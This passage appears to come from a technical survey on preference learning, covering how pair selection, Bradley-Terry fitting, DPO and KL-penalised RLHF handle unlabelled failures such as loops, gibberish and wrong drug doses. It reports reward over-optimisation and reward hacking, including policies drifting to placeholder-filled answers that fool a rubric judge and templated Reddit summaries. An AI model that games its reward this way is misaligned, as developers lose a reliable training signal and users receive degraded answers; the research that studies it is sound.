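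An independent check can avoid this circularity. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), a model judges an action on a computer from screenshots taken before and after it. The developers sampled five responses per input at temperature 0.8 and used an audited label, not a score, to sort them into chosen and rejected. The 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs. The label covers only the final verdict, so a response with the right verdict and a false explanation can still be chosen. Both responses in a pair must also be complete and correctly formatted, which keeps malformed text out of the rejected responses too.

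Morimura and colleagues' filter discards a pair if a small reward model scores its chosen response below the current policy's response. This protects training from stale or weak chosen responses, but the filter also relies on a reward model, so a bad response that the model overrates would pass.

### Looking for harder rejected responses

If obviously bad responses are too easy to learn from, a developer may want rejected responses that are harder to tell from good ones. Adaptive sampling, margin-based acceptance and lower temperatures all change which responses are rejected, but only lower temperatures reliably make them harder to distinguish from good ones.

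Adaptive sampling mainly saves computation. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) samples one response at a time and stops when the expected improvement in the best score no longer justifies drawing another. Over seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems, this gave about the same accuracy as a fixed 16 samples, and the number of samples needed per prompt fell as training went on. The expected worst score is μ − 1.77σ for 16 samples and μ − 1.16σ for five, so smaller pools tend to produce harder rejected responses as a side effect. When deciding whether to stop, the method replaces extremely low scores with the current mean. It depends on an accurate reward model.

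Margin-based acceptance, as Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, define it, favours easier pairs. It keeps a pair with score gap Δ with probability

p = exp((Δ − Δmax) / b)

where Δmax is the largest gap for that prompt and b sets how selective the rule is. At b = 0.1, which Ge and colleagues used in a key comparison, the pair with the largest gap always survives. One whose gap is 0.2 smaller survives 14% of the time, and one whose gap is 0.5 smaller survives 0.7% of the time. Their aim was a shopping assistant that calls the right tools without needless reasoning, and the trained model reached 89.2% accuracy with an average of 88 tokens. That result also needed an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Without it, accuracy was 63.8% and the average output was 452 tokens.

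*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a different margin rule that does favour hard pairs. It multiplies the score gap by σ(−m), where m is an estimate of how strongly the policy already favours the better response. A pair with a gap of 4 and m = 3 gets 4 × 0.047 = 0.19, while a pair with a gap of 2 and m = 0 gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The rule therefore ranks the second pair higher, because the policy does not yet favour its better response. But the rule assumes the scores are accurate, so a pair could rank very high even if its chosen response is a failure that was scored too highly and that the policy rarely produces.

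Lowering the temperature makes the policy's mistakes more plausible. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with four kinds of rejected response. Unrelated answers helped least, then answers to a related problem, then wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, and wrong answers sampled at a more suitable temperature helped most. On AlpacaEval 2, lower temperatures helped at first, but below a certain point the responses became too alike and performance fell. Xiao and colleagues' poor results with near-equal pairs fit this pattern. A lower temperature also makes improbable failures rarer in the pool, so they are even less likely to be labelled.

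Less plausible mistakes are sometimes more useful, however. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. In each pair, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected response was a solution that failed at least one test. At every size, failures from smaller models worked better than failures from a model the same size as the one being trained. For a 14-billion-parameter model, switching to failures from a 1-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.3%.

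Model size was only part of the explanation. Cai and colleagues also compared wrong solutions that came from the same source, had similar lengths and passed the same share of tests. Those with lower probability under the reference policy made better rejected responses, with 63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case. The researchers suggest that a likely mistake shares so much with the correct solution that there is little contrast between them.

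For the three larger models, using gibberish as the rejected response added little beyond extra training on the correct solutions, although the 7-billion-parameter model gained more. Real code written for a different problem worked better than gibberish at every model size. These scores count solved programming problems, so they don't measure whether rejecting gibberish made the models less likely to write it.

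## What the fitted reward model cannot know

If annotators never compared loops, gibberish and rare errors with other responses, the labels may have no influence on how a reward model scores them. This is clearest for a reward model that stores a separate number for each response. Real reward models use features shared across responses, so they can score new text, but some of the same gaps remain.

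### A separate score for each response

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had to correct for this when combining several reward models. Each model's scores for the same prompt could be shifted by a different constant, which would make their median meaningless, so the paper adds a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The shift does no harm when a developer trains a policy with a single reward model, because the normalizer Z(x) cancels it.

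A missing comparison is more serious. Suppose the full leap-year explanation beats the single sentence 88% of the time, which puts it 2 points ahead. The loop appears in no comparison, so the loss is the same whether it scores 10 points below the explanation or 10 above.

Having some comparisons may not be enough either. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a condition that the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. proved in 1957. Best-fitting finite scores exist for all items only if there is no way to split the items into two groups such that the first group won every comparison between them. If the groups never met, the first group trivially won every comparison, so the condition fails. Put another way, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item. Butler and Whelan apply the same idea to any two items,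 A and B:

| Chains of wins | Fitted chance that A beats B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B and from B to A | Between 0 and 1 | The explanation and the single sentence, if each won some comparisons |
| Only from A to B | 1 | The explanation and a falsehood that lost every comparison |
| Neither way | Any value from 0 to 1 | The loop and anything else |

The last row also covers some labelled responses. If annotators preferred the explanation to both a falsehood and an insult, but never compared those two with each other or with any other response, the data don't determine which of the two ranks higher.

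By this standard, most preference datasets determine very little. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different language models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response from random pairs would require at least on the order of N log N comparisons. With only one comparison per response, fitting separate scores would increase every winner's lead without limit, and no chain of comparisons would link one pair to another. Reward models therefore have to predict scores from features, much as sports analysts predict a new team's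 strength from its line-up or funding.

### When one feature never varies

The features usually come from a pretrained language model. When the score is a weighted sum of them, fitting the weights means running a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

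Two features are enough to show the problem. Let helpfulness, h, be the number of relevant facts in a response, and let coherence, c, be 1 for readable text and 0 for gibberish. The true reward is h + 3c. For any pair, a reward model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts that the first response leads by

w₁ · (h₁ − h₂) + w₂ · (c₁ − c₂)

If screening has removed all the gibberish, both responses in every pair have c = 1, and the second term is zero whatever the value of w₂. Enough labels will bring w₁ close to its true value of 1, but a w₂ of 3, 0 or −50 will fit them equally well. Developers often add regularisation, a small penalty on large weights. A non-zero w₂ increases the penalty without improving the fit, so regularisation sets it to 0.

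| Response | h | c | True reward | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable answer with one relevant fact | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gibberish that mentions two relevant facts | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reward model now scores the gibberish above the readable answer. Collecting more labels from the same screened pool would not change this, because no pair in that pool carries any information about w₂, whereas the easy pairs in the discussion of screening carried a little. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, because test pairs from that pool also have c = 1, and the model ranks them correctly.

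Including gibberish in some pairs helps only if the pairs are varied enough. Suppose that in every pair, the worse response is gibberish and the better one is readable and has exactly one more fact. The predicted lead is then always w₁ + w₂, and the labels determine only this sum, which is 4. A penalty on the squared weights would split the sum evenly, giving 2 and 2, and both responses in the table would score 4. To separate the two weights, the developer also needs pairs in which helpfulness and coherence differ in other proportions.

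### The general form

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version for any number of features, on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. With d again as the list of feature differences in a pair, let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over all labelled pairs. If e is the list of errors in the fitted weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ

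√(eᵀ Σ e) ≤ C · √((m + log(1/δ)) / n)

where m is the number of features, n is the number of pairs, and C is a constant that depends on how large the features and weights can be. The left side counts an error only to the extent that the feature differences vary in its direction. In the two-feature example, Σ has a zero for coherence, so an error of 3 in w₂ adds nothing to the left side, and neither would an error of 3,000.

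Regularisation doesn't make the bound informative in directions without data. It adds a small number λ to the diagonal of Σ, but it also adds λB² under the square root on the right, where B is the assumed limit on the size of the weights. In a direction without data, the bound then guarantees only that the error is at most some constant times B, which is hardly more than the developer assumed at the start. *ResponseRank* states the limit less formally, saying that scores can be meaningfully compared only between responses or features that similar training comparisons connect.

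Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many labels the developer collects. If the developer instead judges each choice by the lowest reward consistent with the data, an approach called pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Pessimism needs a sensible reference point, though. In the two-feature example, the data give no information about w₂, which affects the score of a readable answer but not the score of gibberish. A naive pessimistic method would therefore mark down the readable answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest first subtracting a reference set of features, such as the most common one in the data, from each response's features. If the reference is a typical readable response, the uncertainty falls on the gibberish instead.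 They note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they see the penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical way to introduce pessimism.

### What pretraining supplies

Real reward models often do better than the two-feature model, partly because a screen rarely makes a feature constant. Suppose the coherence of the surviving responses varies between 0.9 and 1. Two equally helpful responses that differ by 0.1 in coherence differ by 0.3 points in reward, and comparing them gives about one-eighteenth as much information about w₂ as comparing readable text with gibberish. With a large dataset, the model could still learn the right weight. It would then give gibberish a low score without having seen any labelled examples of it, provided that the reward falls linearly with coherence down to c = 0.

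Pretraining makes this kind of generalisation more likely. A language model has to distinguish fluent from broken text to predict the next word well, so gibberish probably lies in the same direction as clumsy writing in its feature space, only further along.

Pretraining also sets a reward model's starting point, and any part of the network that the labels don't affect stays roughly there. Two reward models trained on the same labels can therefore disagree if they started from different pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although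 the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Across ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities the original pretrained models gave these words. In their own training runs, the bias was surprisingly durable as they added preference data. One-word answers are probably rare in preference datasets, so the labels leave much of how a reward model scores them undetermined. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar but slight effect on full responses, with reward models favouring those from their own base model whatever their training data.

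Even a different random seed in pretraining can change which response a reward model prefers. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in the seed and trained five reward models from each. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Reward models that share pretrained features can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained on top of one frozen network. The layers' scores differed by more than a constant.

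The labels therefore don't determine how a reward model will score a response that loops or gives a wrong drug dose, and neither does starting from a capable language model, so developers have to measure those scores.

### Coverage and hard filters

A second body of theory looks at responses instead of features. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the ratio

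π(y|x) / q(y|x)

where π is the policy and q is the distribution from which the labelled responses come. If a certain falsehood makes up 0.1% of the labelled responses to a prompt and 10% of the policy's answers, its ratio is 100.

Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some number C for every prompt, response and possible policy. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the reward lost through imperfect training is at most on the order of C · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the labelled distribution, so the guarantee is weak when C is large.

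Global coverage is a very strong requirement. For each response, there is a possible policy that always gives it, so q must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. If a 200-token response involved only two choices at each token, there would be 2²⁰⁰ possible responses, and C would have to be at least about 10⁶⁰.

DPO needs global coverage, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, because they apply the KL penalty differently. Online reinforcement learning computes the penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, so the penalty applies to loops once the policy starts producing them. When all scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the best policy cannot exceed 2R/β, so only policies within that distance matter. With R = 5 and β = 0.5, the limit is 20, which still allows large changes. DPO computes its loss only on the labelled pairs, so the loss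 doesn't directly change when probability moves to an unlabelled response. Its implied reward, β log(π/π₀), also has no upper limit.

Song and colleagues assume that the labelled responses come from the reference policy, and a hard filter breaks that assumption. If the filter deletes every loop, q is zero for loops and the ratio is infinite for any policy that can produce one. Local coverage also fails, because the reference policy is at distance zero from itself and can produce loops. The theorem therefore no longer establishes an advantage for online reinforcement learning on filtered data. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves, but the labels do not bound the reward model's error on loops.

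Reweighting can correct for a filter only if some of each kind of response gets through. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 loops and a screen keeps a random 1% of them. The developer can give each of the ten remaining loops a weight of 100, so that together they count as 1,000. The estimate will be noisy because it relies on ten examples, but it will be right on average. If the screen keeps no loops, then q = 0 and the weight π/q is undefined. Reweighting the other responses cannot supply the missing labels.

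Shared features can make up for missing responses. In another example from Song and colleagues, the features of the second of three responses lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. The true rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1, and annotators compare only the first two responses. The model learns a gap of 4.5 from their labels, and because the third response is the same distance further along the same line, its score must be another 4.5 points lower. The same filter can be harmless or damaging, depending on whether the remaining pairs cover the feature directions of the deleted responses.

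### Where DPO can put the probability

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three responses to show how DPO can favour one that nobody labelled. The data contain a single pair, in which the first response beat the second.

| Policy | Chosen response | Rejected response | Unlabelled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
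| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the trained probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, so the policies in the second and third rows fit the data equally well. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot produce the second row, because a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

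The problem doesn't depend on the example's reference probability of exactly zero or its pair with no disagreement. Suppose the reference policy gives the unlabelled response 2% and the other two 49% each, and the labels imply a reward 2 points higher for the chosen response. At β = 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest when the chosen response is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8% satisfy this, but so do 9.82% and 0.18%, which leave 90% for the unlabelled response. A KL penalty over the whole distribution would distinguish them, since their divergences from the reference policy are about 0.6 and 3.3. However, if a reward model gave the unlabelled response a high enough score, reinforcement learning would also shift probability towards it.

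Song and colleagues show that very small errors in DPO's implied rewards can move probability to a response that the reference policy never produced. If the implied rewards for both labelled responses are 0.01 too low and β = 0.1, the probabilities of those two responses add up to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% goes to this third response.

Xu and colleagues saw the effect in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unlabelled responses too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. For competitive programming, they trained a 34-billion-parameter model with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from a public dataset. The model had solved 15.2% of test problems before this training. After one pass through the data, it solved none and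 wrote many meaningless snippets of code. PPO instead raised the share solved to 22.4%. The comparison favours PPO, because its reward came from running the programs. Still, the DPO result shows that training a model to prefer correct programs over incorrect ones doesn't necessarily stop it from writing nonsense.

The DPO loss doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, but the training process makes some destinations more likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single update can shift probability to other outputs, especially those that were already likely, and mentions repetitive text as a possible result. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model, where probability became concentrated on high-confidence outputs and responses that were already improbable lost a disproportionate share. Repetitive text that is already likely may therefore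 be a greater danger under DPO than rare gibberish.

Moving probability to unlabelled responses can also improve a model. According to *C2-DPO* (2025), the best results usually come from making some unseen answers more likely. Song and colleagues tested when this works. In one simulation, 100 responses were described by 16 shared features, and only half were labelled. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was unlabelled. In another, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO also raised the average probability of the unlabelled responses, but the data gave no way to tell which of them were good.

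Developers can limit this freedom without collecting more labels. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on fresh unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's divergence from the reference policy fell from 44.9 to 27.1, and its win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not, and extends the second part to all possible responses. To make this practical, it treats all the unlabelled responses as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In the ideal version of the method, training multiplies the probability of every unlabelled response to a prompt by the same constant. This prevents DPO from favouring one unlabelled response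 over another, but it treats a looping response that a filter removed in the same way as a good answer that was never sampled.

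## When optimisation reaches an unlabelled failure

A reward model may give an unlabelled loop or drug dose the wrong score, but the error does no harm until training acts on it. One theoretical argument is that most of these errors never matter, because training moves the policy away from bad responses regardless of how they rank against each other.

### Which scoring errors matter

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out which reward model errors do the most damage. They assume that the true quality of the reference policy's responses is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so a response with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. They also assume that the reward model's scores depend only on true quality and have the same uniform distribution, so the model can err only by ranking responses in the wrong order.

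Their theorem describes the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on β, however badly the reward model orders the responses. The win rate, which is the chance that the trained policy's response beats one from the reference policy, is

win rate = ∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where g(u) is the true quality of the responses that the reward model scores at u. The exponential gives high scores far more weight than low ones. At β = 0.1, a score of 1 counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as a score of 0.5.

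Zhang, Wang and colleagues then consider a reward model that ranks some responses in reverse order. In the "worst c% wrong" case, it reverses the order of the worst c% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. In the "top c% wrong" case, it reverses the order of the best c% instead. The table gives win rates from the formula, in percent. Its last row adds a case that swaps the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1% of responses.

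| Error in the reward model | β = 0.5 (KL 0.15) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.30) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 65.6 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Worst 50% reversed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 98.0 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 45.4 | 64.2 | 97.4 |
| Best 10% reversed | 65.6 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Best 50% reversed | 59.7 | 59.5 | 52.0 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 63.7 | 80.6 | 59.0 |

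Reversing the worst half lowers the win rate by about 2 points under light optimisation and by almost nothing under heavy optimisation. Reversing the best half does much more harm, with the win rate peaking at about 63% near β = 0.2 and falling as β shrinks further, although the average score keeps rising. This pattern, in which the score rises while true quality falls, is called over-optimisation.

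In the last row, only 2% of responses have the wrong score, yet at β = 0.02 the win rate drops from 98% to 59%. The policy takes 39% of its answers from the 1% of responses that are actually worst. A developer can therefore ignore the order of the bad responses only if all of them score low. The reward model has to be accurate on every response it scores highly, and these can include unlabelled failures.

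The two assumptions also make failures look milder than they may be. The first treats quality as uniform, which makes it a percentile. A dangerous drug dose and a dull answer might then differ by only 0.01, and a policy that gave the dangerous dose in 1% of its answers would lose at most 1 point of win rate. The second assumption caps every score at 1, so at β = 0.1 optimisation can raise the probability of one response relative to another by at most a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Real reward models seldom have such a cap, and a response unlike any in the training data may score far above ordinary ones.

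*Chasing the Tail* supports the claim about good responses. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them by comparing pairs of answers. Rubrics refined with a pair from a stronger model were 45.8% accurate on pairs of good responses and 66.7% accurate on pairs of weak ones, counting ties as errors. With a pair from a weaker model, the figures were 42.2% and 67.9%. The rubrics refined with the stronger model's answers produced the better policy, with a win rate of 36.8% on general prompts compared with 33.5%, so accuracy among good responses seems to have mattered more. But the weak responses were ordinary samples from the base model, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a loop or an invented fact scores as excellent.

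### The odds of a one-in-a-million failure

The exact solution also tells us how common such a failure becomes. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (which mostly generate images), states the rule as a ratio: training multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of their score difference divided by β. Suppose a failure region has probability q under the reference policy and scores Δ points above everything else, and all other responses score the same. Its share of the trained policy's outputs is then

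q · e^(Δ/β) / (1 − q + q · e^(Δ/β))

For a one-in-a-million failure, this gives:

| Δ/β | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 1 million | 50% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 77% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8% |

At β = 0.5, raising the failure's score by only 2.5 points increases its share from 2% to 77%. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.33 has the same effect when the failure leads by 5 points.

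Ordinary responses vary in score, and the higher-scoring ones gain probability too. If their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the failure must score an extra s²/(2β) above the average to reach the same share. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the extra is 1 point, so a failure needs a score 6 points above the average to make up 2.2% of outputs.

Best-of-64 sampling, by contrast, can return the failure only if it is among the 64 samples, however high it scores. That happens in 0.0064% of sets of 64, and an even chance of drawing the failure would take about 693,000 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for n = 64. A policy that puts 2.2% on the failure and otherwise copies the reference policy has a divergence of only 0.19, yet it produces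 the failure more than 300 times as often as best-of-64 does. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that a policy will rarely produce the failure. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

Testing the reward model on ordinary samples would not reveal that it scores a rare, poor output too highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, with acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Because the third output is so rare under the reference policy, scores and acceptability are still positively correlated. Heavy optimisation then shifts probability to it. Liu,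 Shi and Sun describe the general problem, in which a reward model can be accurate on average over the compared responses while the policy concentrates on responses where the model's errors are large and positive.

### Why training may never find the failure

A policy in training learns from the responses it samples, and it may never sample the failure. A run of 500 steps with 1,024 rollouts each draws 512,000 responses. If the failure's probability stays at one in a million throughout, it has a 40% chance of appearing at least once. In the other 60% of runs, the reward model never scores it. The exact solution may put 77% of the policy's outputs on the failure, but a real run with the same β could end up producing it almost never.

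If the failure appears, its score can dominate the update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) illustrates this with a GRPO group in which a confusing response scores 20.0 and a helpful one scores 8.0. The confusing response raises the group's average to 9.0, so it gets an advantage of +1.66, while the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and training lowers its probability.

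GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which limits how strongly one response can affect an update. In a group of 16, a single outlier can get an advantage of at most about 3.9, however extreme its score. Even if one update doubled the failure's probability, that probability would be only one in 500,000, and the run might well end before the failure appeared again.

Training finds a failure more easily when a series of small changes leads to it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Some of the policy's rollouts are slightly longer than the rest and score slightly higher, so the average length grows, and the next rollouts include longer ones still. Eventually the answers are longer than any the annotators compared. A wrong number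 in an otherwise normal answer has to turn up by chance, because there are no intermediate steps between 5 milligrams and 50 for training to reinforce.

A failure can do harm without outscoring the best answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful errors in this kind of training. The familiar one scores a bad output above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. The other gives a bad output a mediocre score, above the policy's initial average but below the best output's score. The policy can then move towards the bad output first and stall near it, which delays improvement in true quality. In the exact solution, a mediocre score would do little damage because better answers gain more.

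### From endless rallies to scaling curves

Researchers saw this problem before they used preference learning on large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The early labels had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that no label covered. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

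Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, trained several language models to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty. People then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

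The most heavily optimised policy used the same template whatever the post was about. Someone "stubbornly" did something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", and the summary ended with a misspelt plea for help. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was about 250. If most of its summaries had a log-ratio near that average, the reference policy would have written one like them less than once in 10¹⁰⁸ attempts, so no candidate pool could have included them, even without a filter. Reinforcement learning reached such summaries through many small steps, each starting from a policy that training had already changed.

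Gao and colleagues then measured the pattern. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and tracked the large model's score as the "gold" reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

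reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, ending the policy's movement sooner without giving a better gold reward at the same distance.

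Random error alone cannot explain the decline. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, choosing higher scores still raises the true reward on average, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses moving out of distribution, where the link between score and quality weakens. They labelled pairs of samples from the policy and describe no quality screen, so over-optimisation can occur without pre-filtering. A screen leaves more kinds of response unlabelled, but we can't tell from their experiment how much difference that makes.

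DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted the win rates of policies from DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

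More labels allow more optimisation, but the allowance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in average true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy can then do no better than pick the best of the compared responses, and the expected maximum of N normal variables grows only like √(2 log N).

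If pM is 1,000 and σ is 1, the bound levels off at 3.9 once K exceeds 7.6. With ten times as many comparisons, it levels off at 4.5 once K exceeds 9.9. Past that threshold, moving away from the reference policy can't increase the bound and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true rewards, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain from best-of-n closely followed √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, but both curves grow very slowly.

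The theorem treats responses as independent, so it ignores what a reward model can infer from shared features. The experiments avoid this limitation, but their samples are too small to reliably include very rare failures. Aouad and colleagues computed the KL-penalised policy over a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. A one-in-a-million failure would be missing from more than 99% of such pools, and the computed policy gives a missing response no probability. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test used 60,000 samples, which would include the failure about 6% of the time. The curves from these experiments are good evidence about errors on fairly common responses, but they could show no problem even if the exact solution put most of its probability on a rare failure.

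### Medical and scientific answers in 2026

Over-optimisation still affects current training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to check each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. At about step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

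The stronger judge's score fell more steeply on science questions, dropping about 22 points from its peak of 67.5% by step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A screen for repetition or incomplete answers removes this kind of text before annotation. Here the policy learned to produce it because it satisfied general criteria about structure.

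The stronger judge is also a model and could make errors. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but it would not make one curve fall while the other rose. When Yang and colleagues compared the two judges' verdicts on single criteria at step 600, nearly all of the training judge's mistakes were wrong acceptances. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger judge accepted.

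As a remedy, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no criterion was rewarded every time. Leaving out about half of each rubric raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Scores still fell after their peak, but by less. None of these runs used a reward model fitted to filtered pairs, so they don't measure the harm from missing labels. They do show that even a policy that starts from a capable model can drift into the kind of text developers usually screen out.

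### Where on the scale scores are reliable

A policy also goes wrong more easily when high scores are untrustworthy. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of 164 programming problems, grouped them by score and measured the share of each group that was correct. Over ten repetitions with fresh solutions, high and low scores predicted correctness consistently, while moderate scores were less reliable. The same pattern held on two other programming benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems.

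They then trained policies on selected rollouts. The table shows how well scores predicted correctness among these rollouts (R², where 1 is perfect) and the share of problems each trained policy solved on two of the benchmarks.

| Rollouts used for training | R² before training | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| Best and a random other | 0.922 | 82.9% | 33.0% |
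| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4% | 30.4% |

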